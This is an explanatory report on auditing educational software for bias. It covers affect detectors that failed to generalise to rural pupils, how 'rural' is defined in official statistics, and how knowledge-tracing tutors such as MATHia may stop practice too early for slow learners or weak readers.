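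At the time, these detectors were not accurate enough for teachers to rely on when deciding whether a pupil needed help. Researchers mostly used them to study large numbers of pupils, for instance to test whether boredom in middle school predicts who goes to college. A detector that fails in rural schools would distort what such research concludes about rural pupils, even if no teacher saw its output.

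### Kappa and A′

Accuracy is a poor measure for a detector of something rare. Observers labelled about 80% of the ASSISTments clips as concentration, 12% as boredom, and 4% each as confusion and frustration. A program that never detected boredom would therefore be right 88% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

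Here p₀ is the share of clips on which the detector and the observer agree, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose observers label 120 of 1,000 clips as boredom, and a detector flags 120. If the detector picked its clips at random, about 14 of its flags would be correct, and it would agree with the observers on 78.9% of all clips (0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88). If 42 of its flags are correct, it agrees with the observers on those 42 clips and on the 802 that neither labelled as boredom, or 84.4% of all clips. Kappa is then (0.844 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.26.

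A′ (pronounced "A prime") is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a clip the observer labelled as boredom than to one she didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is essentially the same as the AUC, or area under the curve, that later papers report. Unlike kappa, it doesn't depend on where the researchers set the cut-off for a flag. A detector can rank clips well and still have a low kappa because its cut-off is wrong for a new school.

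### What happened when the detectors moved

Ocumpaugh and colleagues trained separate detectors on pupils from three populations: two rural schools in Maine, three suburban schools in Massachusetts, and an urban setting in Massachusetts. They tested each detector on new pupils from the population it was trained on, and then on the other two populations. They also trained a set of detectors on all three populations combined.

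The table gives their average kappas across the four emotional states. The last column shows how many of the 120 flags in the boredom example would be correct at each kappa.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average kappa | Correct flags out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population | The same population | 0.26 | 42 |
| One population | A different population | 0.03 | 18 |
| All three | Urban pupils | 0.18 | 33 |
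| All three | Suburban pupils | 0.16 | 31 |
| All three | Rural pupils | 0.06 | 21 |
| (Random flags) | | 0.00 | 14 |

Average A′ fell from 0.67 within a population to 0.52 across populations. The detectors had therefore lost nearly all their ability to rank clips, so a badly placed cut-off was not the only problem.

The 2014 detectors weren't very good even on familiar populations. Nasiar and colleagues' observers had to agree with one another at a kappa above 0.6 before they could collect data, and the detectors reached less than half of that. The rural pupils therefore missed out on a rather weak detector, though this doesn't excuse the drop in performance.

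Training on all three populations helped, though much less for rural pupils than for the others. In an earlier, more optimistic summary of the project, *Ensuring Reliability of Educational Data Mining Detectors for Diverse Populations of Learners*, Baker, Ocumpaugh and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.24 for the combined detectors and judged them about as good as detectors built for a single population. The 2014 paper's separate figures for each group are all lower than 0.24, but this apparent discrepancy is not necessarily a mistake.

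If the 0.24 came from testing on all the pupils together, some of it may reflect differences between schools. For example, if observers label 90 of 100 clips as concentration at one school and 50 of 100 at another, a useless detector could label every clip from the first school as concentration and no clip from the second. It would agree with the observers on 140 of the 200 clips, for a kappa of 0.4. Within each school its kappa would be zero, because it gives every pupil there the same label, but an auditor who looked only at the overall figure would miss this. A detector can do this without being given the school's name, because classes differ in which problems they work on and how fast.

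Botelho and colleagues later used neural networks to raise the average AUC on these observations from 0.65 to as much as 0.78, although kappa fell slightly. They acknowledged that they had not tested whether the new detectors were any better at generalizing across urban, suburban and rural students.

### Why the researchers compared places

Researchers usually collect data in schools that are easy to reach and willing to take part, and few of these are rural. Rural pupils are therefore more likely than others to use software that nobody has tested on pupils like them. Ocumpaugh and colleagues also treated place as a partial proxy for race and income, which differed greatly between their three populations.

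They framed the study in terms of "population validity", which they describe as "the ability to generalize across all subgroups", rather than as a test for discrimination. This is a question about measurement, and it applies equally whichever group the detector fails on. A detector trained in Maine that fails in a Massachusetts city lacks population validity just as much as one trained in that city that fails in Maine.

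The study trained detectors on each of the three populations separately. Kizilcec and Lee later called these populations "protected groups" defined by urbanicity, but wrote inaccurately that the detector came from "predominantly urban students" and would eventually spread to more rural schools. Their account is still a reasonable description of the danger, because a company that collected its data near a big university would end up with roughly the detector they describe.

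### Rural, poor, white or from Maine

The conference summary shows that the three populations also differed in several other ways, so it is unclear whether the detectors failed because the pupils were rural.

| Population | State | Schools | Ethnicity (mostly) | Income (mostly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | Maine | 2 | White | Lower |
| Suburban | Massachusetts | 3 | White and East Asian | High |
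| Urban | Massachusetts | 1 | Latino | Lower |

Ocumpaugh and colleagues found that detectors transferred better between urban and suburban pupils than to or from rural ones. This is some evidence that neither income nor ethnicity alone explains the pattern. If income alone did, detectors should have transferred best between urban and rural pupils, and if ethnicity alone did, between suburban and rural pupils. But the urban and suburban schools were in the same state, so the pattern fits a difference between Massachusetts and Maine just as well as a difference between city and country.

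The state could plausibly matter. Maine began giving laptops to all its seventh- and eighth-graders in the early 2000s, so its pupils may have been more used to working on a computer, and their teachers may have used ASSISTments differently. To separate the effect of the state from that of the type of area, researchers would need rural schools in Massachusetts and urban schools in Maine. Botelho and colleagues count 7,663 observations in this dataset, but the sample size for this question is six, because the observations come from only six schools.

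Even schools of the same type differed. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, reused the ASSISTments observations to test whether old data from one school could reduce the number of new observations needed in another. One suburban school had supplied 1,598 of the 1,772 suburban observations, so "suburban" here largely means one school. A concentration detector for that school that was first trained on data from a second suburban school eventually did about as well as one that started with the school's own data, under two of the three methods they tried. When they started with data from the third suburban school, the AUC was initially about 0.30 lower, and it ended below 0.5 under all three methods.

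By comparison, moving a detector between urban and suburban schools did little harm when Karumbaiah and colleagues trained on all the available data. A detector trained on suburban pupils scored 0.663 on urban pupils, against 0.657 for one trained on urban pupils. On suburban pupils, a detector trained on urban pupils scored 0.045 lower than one trained on suburban pupils. The study looked only at concentration, and its two small suburban schools contributed about 100 and 70 observations, so some of the contrast between those schools may be noise. Still, these results give little reason to think that urbanicity is the main difference between schools.

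They left out the rural schools because of "data quality issues", which they did not explain. They also count three rural schools, not two. If the rural logs or labels were faulty, the low kappa for rural pupils may partly reflect bad data, since a detector can't agree consistently with unreliable labels.

Another difficulty is that the labels record what an observer thinks she sees. In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (2019), experts in the United States agreed with one another about students' emotional states but agreed "fairly poorly" with experts in Turkey. The choice of expert also affected how well detectors appeared to work. In instructional sessions, a boredom detector that used context and performance scored 0.59 with the American labels and 0.88 with the Turkish ones, where 1 is perfect. Massachusetts and Maine differ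 much less in culture, but an observer from a city could still mistake a quiet rural pupil for a bored one. That mistake would enter both the training data and the test data, so comparing error rates would not reveal it.

Karumbaiah and colleagues also report that observers recorded concentration in 94% of the suburban observations and 56% of the urban ones. The suburban pupils may really have been that much more absorbed, or they may have had easier problems, a stricter teacher or a more generous observer. Any of these differences would make a detector trained in one place perform worse in the other, but only some of them are related to urbanicity.

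### A study of 69,174 students

In a much larger study, *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found that detectors trained on one group of students worked about as well on other groups. They used a school year of data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. They divided the students into clusters by how they used the platform and by demographic features, trained a model on each cluster, and tested it on the others. Separate models for each cluster worked only slightly better than one model for everybody.

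*Time to Scale* (Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello, 2019) describes the data, which came from a platform called Algebra Nation and include 133,966 instances of 18 emotional states, about two per student. Students reported their own emotions, so the study avoids the problem of observers misreading pupils from unfamiliar places, although students may differ in what they mean by "bored".

Jensen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found that models trained on fewer than 1,500 examples were unstable, which made their transfer results hard to interpret. The 2014 study may therefore have had too little data, since Karumbaiah and colleagues had only 755 usable urban observations from the same project. The threshold may not apply exactly, because an observer's label and a pupil's own report are different kinds of data. But a detector trained on a few hundred clips from one school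 could easily learn patterns peculiar to that school and fail at another, whether or not it was rural.

A model could still fail rural students, because the clusters grouped students by how they used the platform, not by whether they were urban, suburban or rural. Each cluster could include students from all three kinds of place, and good average results in every cluster could hide poor results for the rural students in them. The comparison of women and men in the 1,000-student college course hid a failure in the same way.

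Based on the two studies together, small samples from a few schools probably caused much of the failure in 2014, and large and varied training data would probably remove much of it. How much would remain for rural students is unknown. The next step would be to compare students by location in a dataset as large as Jensen and colleagues'.

Recent work has not filled this gap. Nasiar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on bias in detectors of emotion "remains limited", and they still cited the 2014 study for urbanicity. The pupils in their own study all went to school in a small city. *Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives* (2026) is a qualitative study of what educators think about the effects of generative AI in rural American high schools. It may help auditors decide what to look for, but it doesn't measure whether a program makes more errors for rural students than for others.

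### What counts as rural

Anyone who repeated the study would first have to decide which students are rural. American researchers usually use the locale codes that the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, gives every school. The codes divide places into cities, suburbs, towns and rural areas, each with three subtypes.

Rural subtypes depend on distance from urban areas. According to NCES's *Locale Definitions*, a "rural fringe" school is within 5 miles of an urbanized area (a built-up area of at least 50,000 people) or within 2.5 miles of a smaller urban cluster. A "rural remote" school is more than 25 miles from an urbanized area and more than 10 miles from an urban cluster. A school just outside Boston's suburbs and one in northern Maine can therefore both be rural. An audit that compares only urban, suburban and rural students also has to assign towns to one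 of those groups.

The UK has no single definition either. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes one classification for England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own.

The table shows how five official definitions would classify a school in a town of 4,000 people and 1,700 homes, 12 miles from a city of 100,000 and far from any other town.

| Definition | Smallest place that isn't rural | This school |
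|---|---|---|
| NCES, using 2010 census criteria | 2,500 people | Town (distant) |
| NCES, using 2020 census criteria | 5,000 people or 2,000 homes | Rural (distant) |
| England and Wales | 10,000 people | Rural |
| Scotland | 3,000 people | Small town |
| Northern Ireland | 5,000 people | Rural |

In the United States, this school's group depends on which criteria are used, because the Census Bureau raised its minimum size for an urban area after the 2020 census. One set of NCES boundaries used maps from 2020 but still defined suburbs and towns by the 2010 criteria. If the town had 8,000 people instead of 4,000, it would count as a town under both American versions but as rural in England.

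The classification for England and Wales has changed too. The 2011 version measured how sparsely populated the surrounding area was. The 2021 version replaces this with "relative access" to towns and cities of more than 75,000 people, according to ONS. The new measure accounts for travel times and the road network, and ONS (2026) describes it as a proxy for people's chance of reaching jobs and services. ONS used to classify larger areas with both urban and rural parts by counting the parts of each kind, but now goes by where most of the people live. *About the Digest and Rural Definitions* (2025) explains that the government released the 2021 version on 6 March 2025, but that its main digest of rural statistics was still using the 2011 version later that month.

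Conclusions about how many rural students finish college depend on which definition of rural a researcher uses, and NCES changed its definition from one national survey of students to the next.

An auditor may also have only the school district's code. Under the NCES rule, a district with 60% of its students in "rural distant" schools and 40% in town schools counts as rural distant. An audit that used the district's code would put the students in town schools in the wrong group.

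Even a correct location code for a school doesn't show where its pupils live. Many pupils at a school in a town may come by bus from farms 15 miles away. Which location matters depends on why the software might fail. If a slow internet connection makes a pupil look as though she is pausing to think, the auditor needs to know where she does her homework. The school's location is the better guide if the problem comes from how a small school uses the program in class.

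## Slow and fast learners: when tutoring software stops practice too early

Kizilcec and Lee also name fast and slow learners as groups that an auditor might add to the legal lists. Auditors can look up a school's location, but they have to use a student's answers to infer how fast the student learns. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) tested only simulated students and found that tutoring software was more likely to move slow learners on before they had learned a skill.

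### How the software decides that a student has learned a skill

In many tutoring programs, a student practises one skill, such as adding fractions, until the software estimates that she has learned it. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and that she never forgets it once learned. BKT has four parameters for each skill. The values below come from Doroudi and Brunskill's "mixed" model, which they fitted to 200 simulated students drawn equally from slow and fast learners.

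| Parameter | Meaning | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Chance that a student knows the skill before she starts | 0.071 |
| T | Chance that a student without the skill learns it during one attempt | 0.096 |
| G | Chance of guessing the right answer without the skill | 0.209 |
| S | Chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who has the skill | 0.203 |

Let L be the current estimate that the student knows the skill. After each answer, the software first revises L with Bayes' rule:

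After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then adds the chance that she learned the skill during the attempt:

New L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The estimate for a new student starts at 0.071. If she answers the first question correctly, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.23, and accounting for the chance of learning raises it to 0.30. Three more correct answers raise it to 0.66, 0.89 and 0.97. The software typically stops practice above 0.95, so four correct answers in a row are enough. If she had got the fourth question wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.71, and she would have needed two more correct answers.

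### Lucky guesses

Doroudi and Brunskill's slow and fast learners all began without the skill, and both groups had a 20% chance of guessing and a 20% chance of slipping. They differed only in T, the chance of learning the skill on each attempt, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.3 for fast ones. After ten attempts, about 60% of slow learners (0.95¹⁰) and about 3% of fast learners (0.7¹⁰) still lack the skill.

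The mixed model uses a single value of T between these two, so a slow and a fast learner who give the same answers get the same estimate. The table compares this estimate with the true probability that each student has learned the skill, if she gets every question right from the start.

| Correct answers so far | Mixed model's estimate | True for a slow learner | True for a fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
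| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

When the software stops after four correct answers, a slow learner has a 16% chance of lacking the skill, while the model's estimate is 3%. Slow learners also have more chances to begin a run of correct guesses before they learn the skill, because learning it takes them 20 attempts on average, compared with between three and four for fast learners.

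Corbett and Anderson had noticed the same problem with real students. In a 1994 paper quoted by Doroudi and Brunskill, they reported that below-average students got more exercises than others but still "less remedial practice than they need". They also found that these students did worse on a later test than the model predicted.

### Five ways to decide when to stop

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners under each of five stopping rules. In the table, "extra attempts" means the average amount of practice students did after they had learned the skill.

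| Stopping rule | Slow learners who lacked the skill | Extra attempts, slow | Fast learners who lacked the skill | Extra attempts, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | 5.5% | 5.0 | 0.3% | 5.1 |
| Each group's true model | 3.0% | 5.6 | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 4.4 | 0.9% | 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 9.9 | 0.02% | 9.8 |
| Additive factor model | 0.2% | 19.4 | 0.02% | 9.7 |

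Under the mixed model, the software moved about 275 slow learners and 15 fast learners on too early. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.95 accepts that up to 5% of students will move on without the skill. The error rate was roughly that high for slow learners and much lower for fast learners. Doroudi and Brunskill concede that the gap may seem small but note that it could grow as later material builds on earlier skills. If a course had 20 skills and these errors were independent, about two-thirds of slow learners would miss at least one skill, compared with 6% of fast learners.

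Giving every student the same amount of practice would be far worse. To get the gap as low as the mixed model did, a school would have to assign so many questions that students would do about 46 unnecessary ones on average.

Using each group's true parameters nearly closes the gap, and Doroudi and Brunskill say that the remaining percentage point is not systematic. Fast learners do slightly worse than under the mixed model because the software stops them sooner. For real students, nobody knows the true parameters, so a designer would have to fit a separate model to each group and know which group a student belonged to before she started. (If the groups were defined by race or sex, separate models could also be unlawful.)

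The three-in-a-row rule did worst, although ASSISTments, the website in the study of rural pupils, has used it. The rule doesn't estimate learning speed, but it still treats all students alike. Requiring five correct answers in a row nearly eliminates the problem for these simulated students, but each then wastes about ten attempts. A designer can't easily tell in advance how long the run should be. Khan Academy found that even when it required ten in a row, students who had needed more questions to reach ten were more likely to get the next one wrong.

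### When students learn gradually

BKT assumes that students learn a skill all at once. In the additive factor model (AFM), by contrast, they get a little better with each attempt. For a single skill, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

Here P is the probability that the student answers question i correctly, θ combines her ability with the difficulty of the skill, and γ is her learning rate.

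In their second experiment, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who learned this way, with a γ of 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. At first, the average student in either group has about a 12% chance of answering a question correctly. By the twentieth question, that chance has risen to 27% for the average slow learner and 50% for the average fast learner.

They then fitted BKT models to these students. BKT cannot represent a half-learned skill, so it treated many of the errors as slips by students who already had the skill. The fitted slip rates were between 41% and 45%, so a student who "knew" the skill would still get only 55% to 59% of questions right.

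When the software using the mixed model stopped practice, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate BKT model to each group lowered these figures to 45% and 56% and left the 11-point gap unchanged. The three-in-a-row rule gave 47% and 58%, and the five-in-a-row rule 67% and 76%. This may explain why, when Corbett and Anderson adjusted BKT's parameters for individual students, weaker students still tended to get lower test scores even though the adjusted model predicted that nearly everybody had mastered the material.

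Doroudi and Brunskill also used the AFM itself to decide when to stop practice. After each answer, the software re-estimated the student's ability and learning rate from her own record. It stopped once the estimated chance of a correct answer had stayed at 95% or more for three attempts. Slow learners finished at 95.5% and fast learners at 96.2%.

This nearly equal result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated students learned exactly as the AFM assumes. By the formula, an average fast learner needs about 50 questions to reach 95%, and an average slow learner needs about 99, which is more than most teachers would set on one skill.

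A harder test of the AFM uses students who learn all at once, as in the first experiment. Almost none of them moved on without the skill, but slow learners did about 19 unnecessary questions each, twice as many as fast learners. Under the five-in-a-row rule, nearly as few students moved on without the skill, and slow learners did half as many unnecessary questions. Doroudi and Brunskill conclude only that the AFM may be more equitable and needs more testing.

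### Two definitions of equity

Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable when teaching brings every demographic group of students to an equal level of knowledge. The outcome is still equitable if a slow learner needs three times as much practice to learn the same skill. They acknowledge that a school could satisfy this definition by giving everybody an enormous amount of practice, so they also consider wasted practice, as a secondary concern. They say they don't mean to persuade readers that theirs is "the correct definition or the only definition".

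The definition affects which stopping rule looks best. If only learning counts, the AFM did best in the first experiment. But it wasted the most time for slow learners, who already needed longer than their classmates and could have spent that time on the next skill.

In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) define a tutoring system as equitable if it teaches every skill to every student in the fewest possible exercises. They accept that no real system can do this, because it would need to know how each student learns before the student answered any questions. But the definition can still be used to compare two systems that teach the same amount in different numbers of exercises.

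They propose a version of BKT that estimates a student's learning speed while she practises. It first treats her as equally likely to be slow or fast. After each answer, it gives more weight to whichever speed predicted that answer better, so nobody has to label her in advance. They tested it on 200 slow and 200 fast simulated learners, using Doroudi and Brunskill's parameters. The table shows the results for a course with 20 skills.

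| Model | Skills learned, slow | Exercises, slow | Skills learned, fast | Exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners' model | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Fast learners' model | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| Mixed model | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Adaptive model | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

The adaptive model gave slow learners slightly more practice than the mixed model and saved fast learners about 50 exercises. When there was only one skill to teach, it was no better than the mixed model, because students gave too few answers to show whether they were slow or fast learners. It also worked reasonably well for students of intermediate speed, who learned 94% of the 20 skills even though the model was not designed for them. However, it assumes that a student learns every skill at the same speed, which was true of the simulated students but may not be true of real ones.

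### Accurate predictions and unequal teaching

Nobody can observe directly whether a student knows a skill, so an auditor can't count the students who moved on too early. Audits such as Dang and colleagues' instead compare how well a model predicts students' next answers. Tschiatschek and colleagues constructed a case in which a model passes this kind of audit, yet one group learns far less than the other.

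One group of simulated students had a 10% chance of learning a skill at each attempt, and the other had a 30% chance. The model predicted both groups' answers about equally well, with an AUC of 0.672 for the slower group and 0.673 for the faster one. But when the software used the model to decide when to stop practice, the slower group learned 29% of the skills and the faster group 75%. With the correct model for each group, both learned 96%, although the slower group needed 308 exercises and the faster group 105.

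AUC depends only on how well a model ranks the answers, but a stopping rule depends on how high the estimate is, which can be badly wrong even when the ranking is good. The example's model was very unrealistic for both groups because it assumed a 65% chance of learning per attempt. Its formula would pass a student who got her first six questions wrong. So the example proves that equal AUCs guarantee little, but it doesn't show how often real tutoring programs have this problem.

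In an audit by Dang and colleagues that used real students' answers, the most accurate of four models also had the largest gap between poorer pupils and others. When they removed the component that estimated each question's difficulty, both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared. The gap also varied widely by skill. The largest was 0.122, more than five times the overall gap of 0.023.

Two standard methods failed to reduce the gap without also ruining the models' accuracy. One changed the weight that each combination of group and answer carried in training, and the other trained the models to hide which group a student belonged to.

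Hiding the difference between groups may make the software worse for the students who are behind. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) explains that if one group really does know less, and a designer forces the model to predict the same average success for both groups, the model will tend to overestimate the weaker group. The software will then offer these students less help and stop their practice too soon.

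They calculate the smallest increase in squared error that this correction can cause:

Minimum cost = p₀p₁Δ² / R²

The two groups' shares of the students are p₀ and p₁, and Δ is the gap in average predicted success. R² measures how much of the variation in group membership the model's information about students explains. With two groups of equal size, a 10-point gap and an R² of 0.125, the added error is 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.125, or 0.02. Hounzinhin and colleagues measured an average added error of about this size in a knowledge-tracing network. Even an error this small can matter, because it pushes the predictions for each group in one direction.

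In their simulated tutoring program, the software's goal and how much help it could give mattered more than hiding the gap. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as a more elaborate method that set a minimum level of knowledge for each group. They didn't test any of this on students using a real tutoring program.

### Whether some students really learn faster

In 2023 Ken Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published evidence that students differ much less in learning speed than in what they know at the start. They analyzed 27 datasets, containing 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, with a version of the Additive Factors Model (AFM) that estimates each student's starting level and learning rate.

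According to The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, the top quarter of students answered 75% of questions correctly at the start of practice, and the bottom quarter 55%. The fastest quarter then gained about 2.6 percentage points with each attempt, and the slowest quarter about 1.7 points. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same findings as the number of attempts needed to reach 80% accuracy. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needs about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 4. A student at the 25th percentile for learning speed needs about 8, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 7.

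In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger says that "achievement gaps come from differences in learning opportunities" and that better access to practice can help close those gaps.

If Koedinger is right, Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations exaggerate the differences in how fast students learn. In their first experiment, fast learners were six times as likely as slow ones to learn at each attempt, and in the second they had twice the learning rate. In Koedinger's data, a student at the 75th percentile learns only about 1.2 times as fast as one at the 25th, by a rough calculation from the medians. Many students whom a teacher would call slow may have started out knowing less.

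BKT can also stop practice too early for students who start behind. Suppose half the students have a 90% chance of knowing a skill at the start and half have a 10% chance, so a single model for everyone starts at about 50%. On each attempt, every student has a 10% chance of learning the skill, a 20% chance of guessing correctly if they don't know it, and a 20% chance of slipping if they do. After two correct answers, the model's estimate reaches 95% and the software stops practice. The true probability is 99% for the students who started ahead but only 74% for those who started behind. A short test before practice would identify the students at risk here, without the software having to estimate how fast anyone learns.

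Koedinger's finding has held up in other data. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) found a similar pattern among more than 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program, but warned of problems with some of the model's other estimates. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of online chemistry courses at two-year colleges, found that students with weaker mathematics started lower but learned at nearly the same rate as other students.

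However, Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates differ more than the paper's language suggests, and a gain of 2.6 points is indeed about 50% larger than one of 1.7. He also objects that the students had usually had a lesson before using the software. Someone who learned quickly from the lesson would start practice ahead, and the analysis would count this as starting knowledge. The research also didn't cover children with disabilities.

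Lee and colleagues raised a more technical problem when they reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets. They kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill and refitted the model to the 20 datasets where the data allowed it. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed.

One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to a student's first five attempts will therefore be steeper than one fitted to 300, and students differ greatly in how many attempts they make. Lee and colleagues claim only that the published estimate depends on which attempts the analysis includes, not that students learn at very different speeds. How much learning speed varies is still an open question.

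### Learning speed as a group

An auditor can't reliably tell slow learners from fast ones using the tutoring program's own records, because the program decides how much practice each student gets, and this affects how fast she appears to learn. A slow learner who guesses four answers correctly leaves a short, perfect record and looks like a fast learner. An auditor who relied on these records would therefore put some of the students whom the software had failed into the wrong group. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that, in fairness audits, groups may differ in their estimated learning rates only because they practised different amounts.

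Learning speed may also depend on the subject. Koedinger and colleagues found that it varied more between students in language courses, including one on Chinese vocabulary, where memory matters more. A student who learns vocabulary slowly might learn geometry at an ordinary speed, so labeling her a slow learner in every subject could be wrong.

Doroudi and Brunskill also suggest that slow learners could represent students from poorer backgrounds or with gaps in their earlier education, but they didn't test whether these students learn more slowly. An auditor worried about poverty should compare students by family income or free school meal status. Most slow learners have no legally protected attribute in common, though disability law may cover some of them.

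Other unlisted groups, such as those based on device or country, are easier to define because an auditor can record them without estimating how a student learns. In *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared users of the language app Duolingo by device and by whether they lived in a developed or a developing country. Both models they tested favoured people on mobile devices.

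To group students by ability, auditors can use a test that is separate from the software. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) divided students on Eedi into four ability groups to check a model that withholds its least certain predictions. The model withheld close to 20% of predictions in each group, but this doesn't show that its remaining predictions were equally good for weaker and stronger students.

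A more direct audit would give students a short test before they used the tutoring program and divide them into quarters by their scores. A week or two after the program recorded a skill as learned and moved a student on, the student would take another test on that skill. The auditor could then compare how many students in each quarter failed the second test, without having to determine whether they had learned slowly or started with less knowledge.

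## Weak readers in a mathematics tutor

A school can test its students' reading before they start on a tutoring program, but the company that makes the program seldom sees the scores. Carnegie Learning, the maker of MATHia, instead estimates how well each student reads from her first steps in the software. Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, used these estimates to compare weak readers with other students. They found small differences overall and large ones on particular skills. (Three of the ten authors work for Carnegie Learning.)

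About half a million American students use MATHia, which relies on Bayesian knowledge tracing to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. Many of its problems are word problems, so a student who understands exponents may misread a question about them and answer wrongly. The software then treats her answer as evidence that she doesn't understand exponents.

### How the software identifies weak readers

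All MATHia students complete the same 36-step lesson on how to use the program before they do any mathematics. One step asks for an animal whose name begins with "e". The obvious answer, elephant, is wrong, so nearly everyone has to ask for a hint and read it. Success in this lesson depends more on reading than on mathematics.

*Generalizing Predictive Models of Reading Ability in Adaptive Mathematics Software* (Almoubayyed, Fancsali and Ritter, 2023) describes a model trained to predict from this lesson whether a student would pass the state's English test at the end of the year. For each step, the model uses whether the student's first answer was right, how many attempts she made, how many hints she asked for, and how often the software corrected a common mistake. Its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.80, so it misjudges some students.

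Carnegie Learning's researchers call the lowest-scoring quarter of students "emerging readers". They didn't use a pass mark because states set different exams, and it was unclear what threshold would suit students across the country.

### Similar errors in opposite directions

Stinar and colleagues studied one school district in the Northeast, with 4,733 students in 2021–22 and 3,816 in 2022–23. They counted the lowest-scoring quarter of each grade as weak readers, though tied scores made the actual shares 23.6% and 24.2% of students in the two years. They fitted their own knowledge-tracing models to students' answers on the 50 most widely used skills, so the audit tests MATHia's method but not necessarily its exact settings.

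The main outcome, "mastery", means only that a student's first answer was correct and that she had not asked for a hint, not that the software judged her to have learned the skill.

| | Emerging readers | Other readers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, actual | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 |
| 2021–22, predicted | 70.8% | 75.2% | 4.4 |
| 2022–23, actual | 67.3% | 74.8% | 7.5 |
| 2022–23, predicted | 67.9% | 73.3% | 5.4 |

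The usual measure of error, which squares the difference between each prediction and the actual answer, was almost identical for the two groups, but squaring removes whether a prediction was too high or too low. On average, the models slightly overestimated emerging readers' performance and slightly underestimated everyone else's, as tends to happen when one model is fitted to both groups. If MATHia also overestimates emerging readers, it may stop some of their practice too early.

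The impact ratio was 0.885 in the first year and 0.878 in the second. Stinar and colleagues interpret these ratios as a small bias towards predicting lower knowledge for emerging readers. However, emerging readers did answer fewer questions correctly, and the ratio of the actual rates in the first year was also 0.885. A model that predicted every answer perfectly would have had the same impact ratio that year.

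This also undermines their suggestion to narrow the gap between the groups by raising the predictions for stronger readers, even if that makes the predictions less accurate. By their own figures, this change would widen the gap and, at least at first, make the predictions more accurate.

### How an average hides differences by skill

The results for individual skills varied much more. The table shows the three skills that Stinar and colleagues report in detail. The percentages show how often the yes-or-no prediction was that a student would answer correctly. They are approximate, calculated from the ratios and gaps in the paper.

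| Skill | Emerging readers | Other readers | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric transform | 99% | 100% | 0.991 |
| Identifying units | 49% | 66% | 0.736 |
| Apply exponent | 41% | 67% | 0.609 |
| All 50 skills, 2021–22 | 59% | 67% | 0.885 |

Thirty-six of the 50 skills were biased against emerging readers as measured by the impact ratio, and 34 were as measured by error rates. These counts appear to include gaps of any size, and about 25 skills would show a gap against emerging readers by chance if there were no real difference.

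The model looks fair on "Geometric transform" mainly because it predicted a correct answer for nearly every student. Its AUC was 0.512, barely better than guessing, so it could hardly distinguish students who would answer correctly from those who wouldn't, whether or not they read well.

Large gaps can disappear in an overall figure. Suppose 100 emerging readers and 300 other students each answer one word problem and solve one equation, and a model predicts whether each answer will be correct.

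| | Emerging readers | Other readers | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | 40 of 100 | 195 of 300 | 0.62 |
| Equation | 80 of 100 | 210 of 300 | 1.14 |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 405 of 600 | 0.89 |

The overall ratio looks similar to MATHia's, although the model predicts much weaker performance for emerging readers on word problems. They are 25 points behind on word problems but 10 points ahead on equations, so the overall gap is only 7.5 points. Skills with more answers also count for more in the total, so a wordy topic that lasts one week of the year barely affects it. Stinar and colleagues describe "identifying units" as the median skill, and its gap of 17.5 points is more than twice the overall gap.

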